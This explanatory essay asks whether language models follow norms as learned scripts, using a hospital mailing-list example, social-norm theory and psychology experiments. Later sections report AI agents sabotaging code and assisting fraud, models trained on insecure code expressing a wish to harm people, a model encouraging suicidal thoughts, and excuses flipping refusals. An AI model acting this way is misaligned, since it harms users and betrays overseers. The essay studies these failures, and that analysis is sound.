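# Do language models follow norms as learned scripts that fail in unfamiliar situations?

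## Schemas, scripts, norms and how language models are trained

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from enormous numbers of examples. The companies that build them also train them to follow norms, such as protecting private information, telling the truth and declining to help with crimes. People follow many norms without thinking, by recognising a type of situation (a funeral, a job interview, a queue) and doing what is expected in it. The script hypothesis is that language models do something similar, with typical features of familiar situations triggering learned behaviour that lapses when those features are missing.

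Suppose a hospital uses a model as an assistant. A stranger asks about a neighbour's diagnosis, and the model declines to answer. The hospital then connects the same model to its database, and an administrator asks it to send an outside printing firm the addresses for the diabetes clinic's newsletter. The request doesn't mention privacy, but the list identifies people with diabetes, so sending it to a firm with no right to see it would disclose medical information, just as answering the stranger would have. The model might ask whether the firm may have the list, or it might just send it.

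In both cases, someone without a right to medical information would get it. That is the norm-relevant fact, meaning the feature that makes the norm apply. The cases differ in their cues, which are features that usually accompany situations where a norm applies but do not themselves make it apply. Here the cues were a nosy stranger, the word "diagnosis" and the question-and-answer format. The model will protect the list if its discretion depends on the norm-relevant fact, but may well let the list go to the printer if its discretion depends on the cues.

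### The restaurant script

A schema is a stored, general picture of a kind of thing, person or situation. People use schemas to interpret new instances and to fill in what they do not observe. A script is a schema for an event, and the idea owes a good deal to artificial intelligence. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson wanted computers to understand stories, which is difficult because stories leave most things out. If a story says that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left, every reader knows that he ate the lasagna, though the story never mentions it. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) described a program called SAM that used scripts to understand stories.

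*Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) sets out the full restaurant script, adapted from Schank and Abelson. The script has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner), props (tables, a menu, food, a bill, money, a tip) and entry conditions (the customer is hungry and has money). Its four scenes are entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Each action makes a later one possible; for example, the customer must order before the cook can prepare the food. At the end, the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more.

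The rest comes from defaults, the values a reader assumes until the text supplies others. The waiter is human, may be a man or a woman, and is presumably wearing ordinary clothes. Schank noted in *Using Knowledge to Understand* that a writer can refer to "the waitress" without having introduced one, because the script already contains her. The script also branches. In a cafeteria the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it, and some restaurants take payment at the table and others at the till.

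Schank thought that scripts handle familiar situations and that a different mechanism, which he called plans, handles novel ones. The philosopher Eickers, in *Scripts and Social Cognition*, thinks this underestimates scripts, because they can be combined. For example, someone with a script for buying bread and a script for anger can roughly predict how an angry customer will behave in a bakery and how the person behind the counter might respond. If scripts combine this freely, they can cover some new situations, so a language model that copes with a new mixture of familiar parts may still be relying on scripts.

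### What people do and what they should do

The restaurant script includes both things customers usually do, such as reading the menu, and things they are expected to do, such as leaving a tip (in the United States, at least). When Bower and colleagues asked 33 Stanford undergraduates to list what people do at a restaurant, the answers were very uniform. Of the 730 actions listed, only four were named by just one student. Looking at the menu was among the most common answers, and leaving a tip was less common. Such a list doesn't show that the customer owes the tip. A customer who skips the menu because she knows what she wants has done nothing wrong, but if she leaves no tip, she has let the waiter down and knows that he will think so.

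The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the most exact account of that difference, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a behavioural rule R, a population P, and a type of situation S in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P meet two conditions:

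1. They know that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R in those situations provided they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow R. The normative expectation is that enough other people think they ought to follow it. (Some individuals also need to believe that the others might punish or reward them.)

The preference is conditional, and most of the definition's consequences come from that. On this account, a customer who came to believe that nobody else tipped, or that nobody expected her to, would rather keep the money, whereas she would read the menu whatever other diners did.

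Bicchieri illustrates the point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Adding a norm of cooperation lowers each player's payoff by k, the player's sensitivity to the norm, times the largest loss that a breach inflicts on anyone other than the person who broke it. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 4 − 2k, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if k is greater than 1. With k = 2, a player does best to cooperate with a cooperator (2 against 0) and to defect against a defector (1 against −4). The same person, with the same sensitivity to the norm, will therefore cooperate or defect depending on what she expects the other player to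 do.

A norm can therefore exist even when hardly anyone follows it, if enough people would follow it given the right expectations but don't have them. People may also avoid situations where a norm would apply. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour.

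Normative expectations also differ from a person's own opinion of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates "personal normative beliefs", about what people ought to do, from beliefs about what *others* think people ought to do, and notes that often only the second kind affects behaviour. For example, a diner who thinks tipping is a bad system may still tip because they believe others think they should.

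Patient confidentiality fits this definition only loosely, because it is a legal and professional duty as well as an informal expectation, and a good nurse would presumably keep it even if her colleagues gossiped. It is also unclear whether a language model has preferences or expectations at all. This is less of an obstacle than it looks, because Bicchieri treats people's beliefs and preferences as dispositions that they need not consciously consult. These dispositions show in what a person would do if circumstances changed, such as whether someone who tells the truth out of habit would still do so if everyone lied. Researchers can test a model in a similar way, by changing the circumstances and recording what it does.

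### How a situation calls up a norm

A person can know a norm and be willing to follow it, but still not follow it because it never comes to mind. Norm activation is the step in which someone recognises that a norm applies to their situation, so that the norm guides what they do. Bicchieri describes two routes to a decision. On the deliberational route, a person consciously weighs the options and their consequences. This is slow and tends to happen when a lot is at stake or when the person will have to answer for the choice. On the heuristic route, cues in the situation activate a stored rule and the person acts on it, often without noticing. Bicchieri says this division is a simplification and that people often combine the two.

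Scripts belong to the heuristic route. Bicchieri and McNally (2018), in *Shrieking Sirens*, argue that particular schemas trigger social norms, and that the expectations behind a norm are themselves grounded in scripts and schemas. In a restaurant the process goes like this:

1. The customer takes in a few features (a host, laid tables, someone with a notepad) and categorises the place as a restaurant with table service.
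2. The category activates the script, with its roles and its sequence ending in a bill.
3. The script calls up expectations: other customers tip here, and people think that she should too.
4. Since she prefers to tip when those expectations hold, she leaves the money.

An error at the first step carries through to the later steps. Bicchieri gives the example of someone who tips at a roadside diner they will never visit again, where no reward or punishment could follow, but leaves nothing in a restaurant abroad. She suggests that the traveller may not be sure which norm applies. The traveller may instead have recognised the situation correctly and believe that the locals do not tip. In that case the norm's conditions are not met, and leaving nothing does not violate it. An observer could not tell these two cases apart from the traveller's behaviour. The same problem arises with language models,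 where an observer sees the behaviour and has to infer which step produced it.

People categorise more by resemblance than by definition. Bower and colleagues treat an activity such as eating in a restaurant as a fuzzy concept, with many characteristic features and few, if any, that every instance must have. Even eating is optional, since a person can go through a whole restaurant visit without it, although Schank had counted eating and paying as the crucial parts. Some features are more diagnostic than others, meaning that they occur reliably with the activity and seldom without it. An instance with many diagnostic features is close to the prototype, the most typical case.

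If people sort situations by their similarity to prototypes, a situation can fall about halfway between two of them, and one small feature then determines which script and norm people apply. A bottle of wine from a client is a gift, so the norm of reciprocity applies. If the bottle arrives the week before the client bids for a contract, it starts to look like a bribe, which Bicchieri gives as a case where reciprocity may not apply. The timing of the gift should make a difference, but people are also influenced by features that should not. In experiments on helping, people were less likely to assist someone in distress when other bystanders were present, and they were unaware that the bystanders had influenced them.

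Norms can also be activated by association. In Bicchieri and McNally's account, schemas form a network in which activating one makes its neighbours easier to activate, so a word or an object connected with a norm may be enough to prime it. This is efficient but can cause mistakes. Schank ran into the problem when he considered what should activate a script in a computer program. The word "restaurant" is a good trigger in a sentence about going out to eat, but not in one about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant, because the delivery doesn't involve a meal. His remedy was to restrict the contexts in which the word counts as a trigger, but the program must then recognise the context.

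### How models acquire their conduct

A modern language model learns any scripts it has, such as one for restaurant visits, from training rather than having them written in by hand. For an assistant, that training has two main parts. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning, as the AI company Anthropic explains in its *Persona selection model*. The model trains on millions of documents, including books and web pages. To predict them well, it has to learn a great deal about how events usually go, including restaurant visits. The documents also include examples of people behaving badly, and the prediction task does not favour a clerk who guards a file over one who leaks it.

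Post-training then shapes the predictor into an assistant that behaves in certain ways. As Anthropic describes it, developers set the model up to write the "Assistant" turns in a dialogue with a "User". One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare possible answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Companies may also aim for a general character. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* quotes Anthropic's account of adding "character training" to post-training, starting with its Claude 3 models.

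Post-training teaches language models to give refusals, replies in which the model declines to do what the user asked. The hospital's model gives a refusal when it tells the stranger that it cannot discuss a patient. This kind of exchange, a suspicious request followed by a polite refusal, is easy to put into a training set.

Besides replying to users, models can now act on other systems through tool calls, which are structured commands that might, for example, query a database or send a message. To send the clinic's addresses to the printer, the model would write the name of an operation, the table to export and the recipient in a format that other software can read. That software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text. A refusal is also text that the model produces, but software acts on a tool call at once, so the list may be sent before anyone has read the call. Post-training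 doesn't necessarily cover refusals and tool calls equally. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of the alignment training for the company's Claude 4 models was chat without tool use.

A request to export the list may therefore be out of distribution, that is, unlike the examples the model trained on. The term means little unless we specify how the request differs from those examples and by how much. The newsletter request has an ordinary topic, since refusals often concern medical privacy. Its purpose is less ordinary, because the administrator is trying to reach patients, not pry into their lives. The format is the most unusual part of the request for a model that learned its norms almost entirely from chat.

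Whether a situation is unfamiliar to a model also depends on the stage of training. Pretraining text surely contains mailing lists, printing firms and careless disclosures of both, so the request is hardly strange by that standard. Post-training, however, may have included no case where the right thing to do was to hold back a command. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check, and a claim that a test is out of distribution is often an educated guess. Anthropic's remark about Claude 4 is more useful than most because it identifies a specific area, tool use, where the alignment training of a particular set of models was thin.

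## How scripts guide people, and what people do when no script fits

Psychologists test how far people rely on scripts by changing the wording of a request, or the name of a task, while keeping the facts the same. If behaviour changes, people were responding at least partly to cues. The best-known experiment of this kind took place at a photocopier, but its data are weaker than its fame suggests.

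### An empty reason at the copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, proposed that much behaviour that looks considered is habit. In their view, people recognise a familiar kind of exchange and play their part in it without taking in what the other person has said. To test this, they approached 120 people at a copying machine in the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. An experimenter waited until someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, then asked to go first.

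The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy and worded the request in one of three ways. The plain version was "May I use the xerox machine?" The second added "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since people use a copier to make copies. The third added "because I'm in a rush", which is a real reason.

Someone who attends to the content should treat the plain request and the empty reason alike. Someone who follows a script along the lines of "a favour plus a reason means yes" should treat the empty reason like the real one. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more. They expected people to follow the script for small favours and to attend to the content for large ones. These are the shares who agreed:

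| Wording | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty reason ("I have to make copies") | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real reason ("I'm in a rush") | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large.

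Langer and colleagues thought that either effort or a message with an unfamiliar structure would make people pay attention again. They thought unfamiliar content alone would not, so a strange message in an ordinary form should still get the ordinary response. The hospital administrator's newsletter request is such a message, because it has the form of a routine office errand but fulfilling it would disclose medical information.

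The photocopier experiment tested only the effect of effort, so the researchers ran another by post to test the effect of structure. They sent a pointless questionnaire (one item asked whether forests or playgrounds are more enjoyable places to spend time) to 40 physicians and 40 people picked at random from the Manhattan telephone directory. The covering letter either requested or demanded a reply, and was either signed or unsigned. The researchers considered signed requests and unsigned demands normal. Physicians returned 55 percent of the questionnaires that came with a normal letter and 32 percent of the rest. The other group returned fewer of those with a normal letter, 20 percent compared with 37 percent. The researchers had expected the letter's form to make no difference to this group, and later suggested that these people were probably used to a different kind of letter.

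Before the last experiment, the researchers collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets to establish what was normal, and found that 68 percent were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo with only a request to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request returned it, as did 18 of the 30 who got some other form.

That is suggestive, but 18 out of 30 is high compliance for memos in the wrong form, and returning a stray sheet of paper is an easy courtesy. Langer and colleagues conceded that their subjects may have been thinking, but about something the researchers didn't consider relevant.

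A more basic problem with the photocopier results is that each cell had so few people. For small favours, 9 of 15 people agreed when given no reason and 14 of 15 when given an empty one, a gap of 33 percentage points. The standard error of that gap, the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate, is about 14 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as small as 5 points or as large as 60. The prediction also concerned the difference between this gap and the gap for large favours, which was zero. That difference has a standard error of about 19 points. With both sizes of favour combined, 38 percent agreed when given no reason, 50 percent when given the empty one and 63 percent when given the real one. Even these figures do not match the popular claim that the word "because" works equally well whatever follows it.

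Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, retested the copying-machine result using reasons that had the same form but differed in merit. In her first study, of 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". In two more studies, of 42 and 96 people, reasons within the asker's control got less compliance than the requests from the 1978 experiment, and neither study reproduced the original pattern. In a fourth, 69 undergraduates received instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and their compliance again depended on the content. This was only a partial replication, since Folkes did not repeat the original conditions exactly. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a claim that is hard to dispute but much weaker than the lesson most readers took from the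 experiment.

People at a copier, then, seem to notice when a reason is bad, but it is unclear whether they notice when it is empty. A script could allow for both results if it included a rough check on the reason, such as whether it is rude or selfish. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* leaves no room for such a check, because it uses "script" to mean behaviour with very little thought in it. Schank and Abelson's original idea doesn't require scripts to be so thoughtless, since a waiter can follow the restaurant script and still listen to the order.

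### Changing the name of a game

Better evidence for cues comes from games in which researchers fix the payoffs and change only the name. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots played several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half the players heard a name that suggested the stock market (the "Wall Street" game at Stanford), and half heard one that suggested a community. The community name raised first-round cooperation by 30 to 40 percentage points or more in both groups. Cooperation then fell as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher under the community name.

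The experimenters also asked people who knew the players, such as the students' residential assistants and the pilots' instructors, to predict who would cooperate. Their predictions did not help identify who would cooperate, and the game's name predicted a player's first move better than they did. The raters also underestimated how much the name would matter. Even when they had to consider both names, they shifted their forecasts by only 15 to 20 points.

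A game's name could affect players by changing what they want or what they expect of each other. Bicchieri's account suggests the latter, because it holds that people's preference for following a norm depends on what they expect of others. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment in which players took turns contributing in a repeated game and, surprisingly, contributed more when it was called the Wall Street game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players believed others would do and what they believed others believed, which supports Bicchieri's account. In another experiment, the community name made no difference when players moved in sequence and the second already knew what the first had done, so names seem to matter most when players have to guess what others will do.

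The reversal is also a reason not to assume that a label always has the same effect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found mixed effects of framing in a series of public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a common fund that the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. The players' own preferences and their beliefs about others both predicted what they gave. The type of game also matters. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz described the same choice as either giving or taking. The description changed behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Bicchieri and McNally mistakenly describe the Wall Street experiment as a dictator game. The mistake matters somewhat, because a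 dictator does not need to guess what the other player will do.

People still draw on scripts when researchers leave out the label. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* argues that people who get no label supply their own associations from real life, which influence contributions to a public good much as a label does. A test meant to be neutral may therefore measure the effects of whatever it reminds participants of.

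### Local customs in unfamiliar games

If people bring their own associations, those associations should vary with where they live. In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. University students most often offer half, offer 40 to 45 percent on average, and reject offers of 20 percent about half the time. Across the 15 societies, average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent.

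The Au and the Gnau, two neighbouring peoples of Papua New Guinea, turned down generous offers, which students almost never do. The Au rejected 8 of 30 offers and the Gnau 10 of 25, and they rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it. Someone who wanted money, or only a fair share of it, would have no reason to refuse more than half. David Tracer, the anthropologist who ran these games, attributed the refusals to a local custom of competing by giving gifts, in which accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt.

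Orma herders in Kenya contributed an average of 58 percent of their money in a public goods game. A quarter of the 24 players gave everything, and everyone gave something. In a variant of the game at the University of Michigan, a third of the students gave nothing. Without prompting, the Orma players called the game *harambee*, the Swahili word for a local collection to pay for a public project. In one all-male game, wealth was the only characteristic that predicted how much a player contributed. Richer men gave more, which would fit *harambee* if people expect more from richer households.

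Customs like these seem to explain more than individual differences do. Age, sex, education and wealth generally did not predict how people played, but two features of a society accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers: how much its members gained from cooperating outside the family, and how far they took part in markets and larger communities. Henrich and colleagues say they cannot tell which way the causation runs. It is also easy to find a custom that fits a result after seeing the result. This is less of a concern for the Orma than for the Au and Gnau, because the Orma players named the custom themselves.

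Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, avoided the problem by choosing the custom in advance. Maasai in Kenya use the word *osotua*, literally "umbilical cord", for a bond between people who help each other in need. One of Cronk's interviewees called the bond "heavy". A partner asks only for what he needs and gives only what the other needs. The gifts create no debt, even if they go in one direction for years, and the partners' children inherit the bond.

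Cronk ran 50 trust games among Maasai men. Each player started with 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give any part of his money to the second, the experimenter tripled the gift, and the second player could then return as much as he liked. In half of the games the instructions included one extra sentence, "This is an osotua game."

That sentence lowered transfers across both players from 35.3 to 28.2 percent of what each had available, and the amount the first players expected to get back fell from about 90 shillings to 64. The fall in the first players' own transfers, from 38 to 31 percent, could have been chance, and Cronk used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant effect. The sentence also changed the pattern of play. Without it, men who gave more expected more back, as an investor would. Adding it weakened that link, and men who gave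 less received a larger share in return. Cronk thinks the lower transfers shouldn't be read as distrust, since players may have taken a small transfer as a sign of need and responded to it.

The players were strangers who had asked each other for nothing, so no *osotua* bond existed between them, yet the word alone shifted their behaviour towards the norm. In the other half of the games, played without the word, men who knew the norm just as well showed little sign of following it. Gerkey, in *Cooperation in Context*, found something similar in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, where people fish and herd in collectives that survive from the Soviet period. Describing a public goods game in terms of those collectives changed the relationship between what people contributed and what they expected.

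### When a situation is new

An anonymous game with a visiting anthropologist is an unfamiliar situation, and people responded to it in different ways. Some competently followed a script that did not fit. If the gift-giving explanation is right, the Au and Gnau players who refused generous offers were avoiding an obligation that could not have arisen, because they played only once and neither player knew who the other was. The secretaries who followed a routine and sent a memo back to a room that did not exist made a smaller mistake of the same kind.

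A situation may also bring no norm to mind. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered an average of 26 percent in the ultimatum game, and more than three quarters of their offers were below 30 percent. They rejected only one offer. Students in Los Angeles offered an average of 48 percent when Henrich used the same procedure with them, so the rules of the game don't explain the low Machiguenga offers. Machiguenga families are almost entirely independent of each other economically, so the players may have had no norm for dividing a windfall with a stranger. They may equally have had a norm that lets the lucky person keep most of it. Either explanation fits the offers, and only interviews or further experiments could show which is right.

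The remaining possibility is that people work out what to do. The photocopier experiment tends to obscure this, but moral psychologists have studied it directly. The two usual ways of deciding that an action is wrong are to ask whether it causes harm and whether it breaks a rule. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) adds a third, universalisation, in which a person asks what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. *How we make moral decisions* (Trafton, 2020) gives the example of a passenger who jumps a turnstile to avoid the fare. One unpaid fare hardly affects the railway, but if everyone avoided paying, the railway would probably go bankrupt and nobody could travel.

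An objection to jumping a turnstile could come from a script, because a rule already forbids it. Universalisation is easier to see where no rule exists yet. In one case from Levine and colleagues, a villager wants to start fishing with a new, more effective hook. The lake can support a few such hooks, but the fish would die out if everyone in the village used one. People judged the villager more harshly when many others also wanted the hook than when few did. Scripts don't explain this difference, because the hook was new, and neither does the harm from his own fishing, which was the same in both cases.

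Levine and colleagues found that adults make such judgements spontaneously and that children show a similar pattern. They present universalisation as one of several mechanisms, alongside thinking about rules and outcomes. It is useful mainly for problems where an action is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if everyone does. It adds little to asking whether an act is harmful when the act is a breach of confidence, because a single disclosure is enough to cause the harm.

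People can also reason about rules they know well. Levine, Edmond Awad and others asked people to judge how acceptable it is to jump a queue in a range of situations. Their answers varied with the circumstances, even though the rule and the setting were familiar. Hardly anyone would send a customer to the end of the queue if she had already paid and came back to the counter for a missing spoon, since she would delay the others by only a few seconds. Someone with only the queue script would have to treat her like every other late arrival, unless the script included that specific exception. It is simpler to suppose that people know roughly what queues are for and allow exceptions that leave the purpose intact.

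A defender of scripts can reply that people could have learned many of the exceptions from experience, without reasoning about what queues are for. Scripts can combine and branch, as Eickers points out, and most adults have often seen people return to a counter for something they forgot. Experience explains the fishing hook case less well, because only the number of other interested people changes. These experiments also record what people *say* about stories. Someone who gives a subtle answer about queues on a questionnaire may still, in a hurry at a real counter, do whatever people at counters usually do.

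Even when people stop to think, irrelevant details such as the language of a question can also influence their moral judgement. In the footbridge dilemma, people decide whether someone should push a large man in front of a runaway tram to stop it from killing five others. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) that 33 percent of people who read the dilemma in a foreign language chose to push him, compared with 20 percent of those who read it in their native language. Later studies have often found the same shift, but meta-analyses have found a smaller average effect, and some experiments with highly proficient bilinguals found none. A common explanation is that a foreign language evokes less emotion, which weakens the immediate sense that pushing a man to his death is forbidden.

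### Comparing models with people

Comparing language models with people is therefore more forgiving than expecting perfect consistency. A model that cooperates more in a "Community" game, or complies with a request because it looks routine, behaves as many people do. Sensitivity to cues does not by itself show that a model follows norms differently from people, or less well.

The conditions that make people stop and think apply less well to language models. For Langer and colleagues, one such condition is effort. A person who would have to wait while a stranger copies 20 pages has a motive to ask whether the stranger's reason is any good. A model has no task of its own to delay, and sending the clinic's mailing list to the printer takes it no more effort than sending a lunch menu. Something else, such as the request itself or the model's training, has to make it stop and consider the request.

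People often follow scripts and sometimes apply the wrong one, but they can also work out a norm in other ways when familiar cues are missing. They can see that a rule's purpose doesn't cover a particular case, or object to a fishing hook that nobody has made a rule about yet. To resemble people in this respect, a model would have to behave well at least some of the time when no surface cue calls for it.

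## The claim that models follow scripts, premise by premise

The script hypothesis implies that language models will fail in situations where people can still improvise. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Models learned their norm-conforming conduct from a limited range of typical situations.
2. The cues of those situations trigger that conduct, and the norm-relevant facts do not.
3. Where the cues are missing, other patterns from training determine what the model does.

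The conclusion is that models will break norms in unfamiliar situations, even where the norms plainly apply. The hospital's model learned discretion from conversations with people who pry, so it would treat the newsletter request as a routine office task and send the list.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the patterns that replace the script might also protect the list. Pretraining text contains many examples of careful clerks, and a model that imitated one would check before exporting anything. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that the substitute pattern is often worse. Suppose the cues are missing from 20 percent of requests that would wrongly disclose private records, and the substitute pattern leads the model to comply with half of those. The model would then disclose records in 10 percent of all such cases. If the substitute pattern led it to comply only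 one time in twenty, the figure would be 1 percent, so all three premises could be true of a model that seldom does harm.

Bad behaviour doesn't establish the premises either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. A model could do such things because it failed to recognise that a norm applied, or because it recognised the norm and broke it anyway. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source, which doesn't make drinking there a norm. Similarly, the model had never leaked a mailing list before the hospital gave it database access, but only because it had no way to.

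### Where the good conduct came from

The best evidence that safety training covers a narrow range of examples comes from Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose safety training included little tool use. When these models misbehaved as agents in staged scenarios, Anthropic considered three explanations. Training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training for other skills might have had side effects, or the safety training might have had gaps. The company settled mainly on gaps, partly because the models' behaviour improved during further reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had caused the problem, more of it should have made the behaviour worse.

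The best objection is that a model trained on examples from a limited range of situations may still learn conduct that extends beyond them. Anthropic found that training material quite unlike the staged scenarios improved behaviour in them. For instance, the company added descriptions of tools to some of its chat-based safety training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour as an agent improved somewhat faster.

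A developer could test this premise on one norm, medical confidentiality, by leaving every example of it out of post-training. If the model still protected patient records across many kinds of request, it must have learned to do so from a broader source, such as pretraining or examples of other norms.

### Cues or facts

Four requests would help to show whether cues or facts trigger the model's discretion. A stranger asks for a neighbour's diagnosis, a patient asks for her own, and the administrator asks the model to send the printer the clinic's mailing list and, separately, the canteen's lunch menu. A model that goes by cues would refuse both the stranger and the patient, and would send the printer both files. A model that goes by the facts would refuse only the stranger and send only the menu. If models reliably went by the facts in these and many similar requests, the premise about cues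 would be false.

Researchers have also looked for the trigger inside models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a "direction" in them, a pattern that becomes stronger when, say, a request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) compared the directions for harmfulness and refusal in two small models and found that they differ in some layers (the successive stages of a model's computation). It found the same structure in five model families. A model can apparently represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in some model families, the decision to refuse depends on a small feature that represents harm and not on the model's much wider representation of moral matters.

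These findings only partly support the premise. A model that uses so little of the information it has will miss any case that the small harm feature does not detect, and the newsletter could be one. But a representation of harm is more abstract than a cue such as the word "diagnosis". And if a model detects the harm and complies anyway, it has recognised the situation and failed at a later step. That is a different fault from the one the script hypothesis describes, and more varied examples might not fix it.

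A more basic objection is that the line between cues and facts is blurred. A model learns about facts only through text, and so does a person reading the administrator's email. To see that the list would disclose diagnoses, both have to connect the words "diabetes clinic" and "addresses". The premise is therefore best read as a matter of degree. A model's conduct may depend more on features that often accompany a disclosure, or more on whatever combination of features amounts to a disclosure, however someone phrases the request.

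### What takes over when the cues are missing

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally set off a user's message. The model continued the text as though the sentence came from a programming file, rather than writing a poem. A model fresh from pretraining might do much the same.

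The best objection to this premise is that some of the model's preferences persist outside its usual role. The same researchers wrote an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would choose between a harmless question about dice (heads) and writing a program to poison a city's water supply (tails). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message instead of replying to it, it made the coin land on heads 88 percent of the time and on tails 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject whenever the researchers gave it the start of a recipe for anthrax without any chat format.

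So models can still follow the norm without the chat format. But mentions of poison and anthrax are alarming cues, and a newsletter has nothing comparable. To refute the premise for less alarming cases, researchers would have to remove the alarming words too, and find that the model still refused to do harm or at least stopped to ask.

### Three rival accounts

If models do not follow scripts, something else must explain why they usually behave well. They might follow stated rules, act from a stable character, or reason from principles.

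The hospital could give the model an explicit rule, such as "Never give information about a patient's health to anyone without a right to it." *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) distinguishes rules from instructions. An instruction, such as "Send this file to the printer", specifies an action that an agent can carry out without understanding the background. A rule covers an open-ended range of cases, and the agent has to judge which cases those are. The hospital's rule will therefore make no difference if nothing in the newsletter request leads the model to connect the mailing list with patients' health.

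Models can follow stated rules to some extent. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) presented rare sequences as the building blocks of a new language and told models to write a story in it. Most models wrote different stories than they did when the same sequences merely appeared in the prompt, so the rule itself had an effect. But merely seeing the sequences also had some effect on every model, which would not happen if models followed rules perfectly.

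*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sets a higher standard for following a rule, drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, a machine can produce any number of correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you and ask you to justify yourself. A weaker sense of rule-following is enough for the hospital, which needs to know whether stating the rule changes what the model does in the cases the rule covers, including unfamiliar ones.

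Marks and colleagues favour the account based on character. They think that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits help predict what the model will do in situations that nobody trained it for. As evidence, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user have also expressed a desire to harm people. Code and violence have little in common on the surface, but someone who secretly writes unsafe code is more likely to be malicious. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same code no longer had this broad effect. That fits the character account well, since writing bad code on request isn't malicious. A defender of scripts could reply that the request had become a new cue for the bad behaviour.

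*Open Character Training* (2025) trained models on descriptions of desirable traits and found that opposing traits, such as arrogance, also became weaker. It concluded that the models had learned the spirit of the descriptions as well as the letter. The result is only modest support for this, because a model could learn the contrast between words like "loving" and "arrogant" from ordinary language.

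A character is also of little use if the model drops it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress. Over the conversation, the model's internal activity drifted away from the pattern associated with the Assistant, and the model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Limiting the drift reduced the problem.

Finally, a model might reason from principles, by asking what confidentiality is for and whether sending the list would defeat that purpose. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* includes one model that deliberates before it answers. An excuse led it to comply with a request that it otherwise refused, and an argument that a harmless request was harmful led it to refuse. Its reasoning clearly affected what it did, but a model can be open to argument without having good judgement, and it might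 still send the list to an administrator with a poor excuse.

The accounts differ in what they lead us to expect when the administrator asks for the mailing list:

| Account | What the model would probably do | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Send the list, because the request looks like an office errand | The model asks whether the firm may have the list, although nothing in the request hints at privacy |
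| Stated rule | Hold the list back if it sees that the rule covers mailing lists | The model behaves the same whether or not the hospital states the rule |
| Stable character | Check first, as a discreet assistant would | The model is discreet in conversation but careless with the database |
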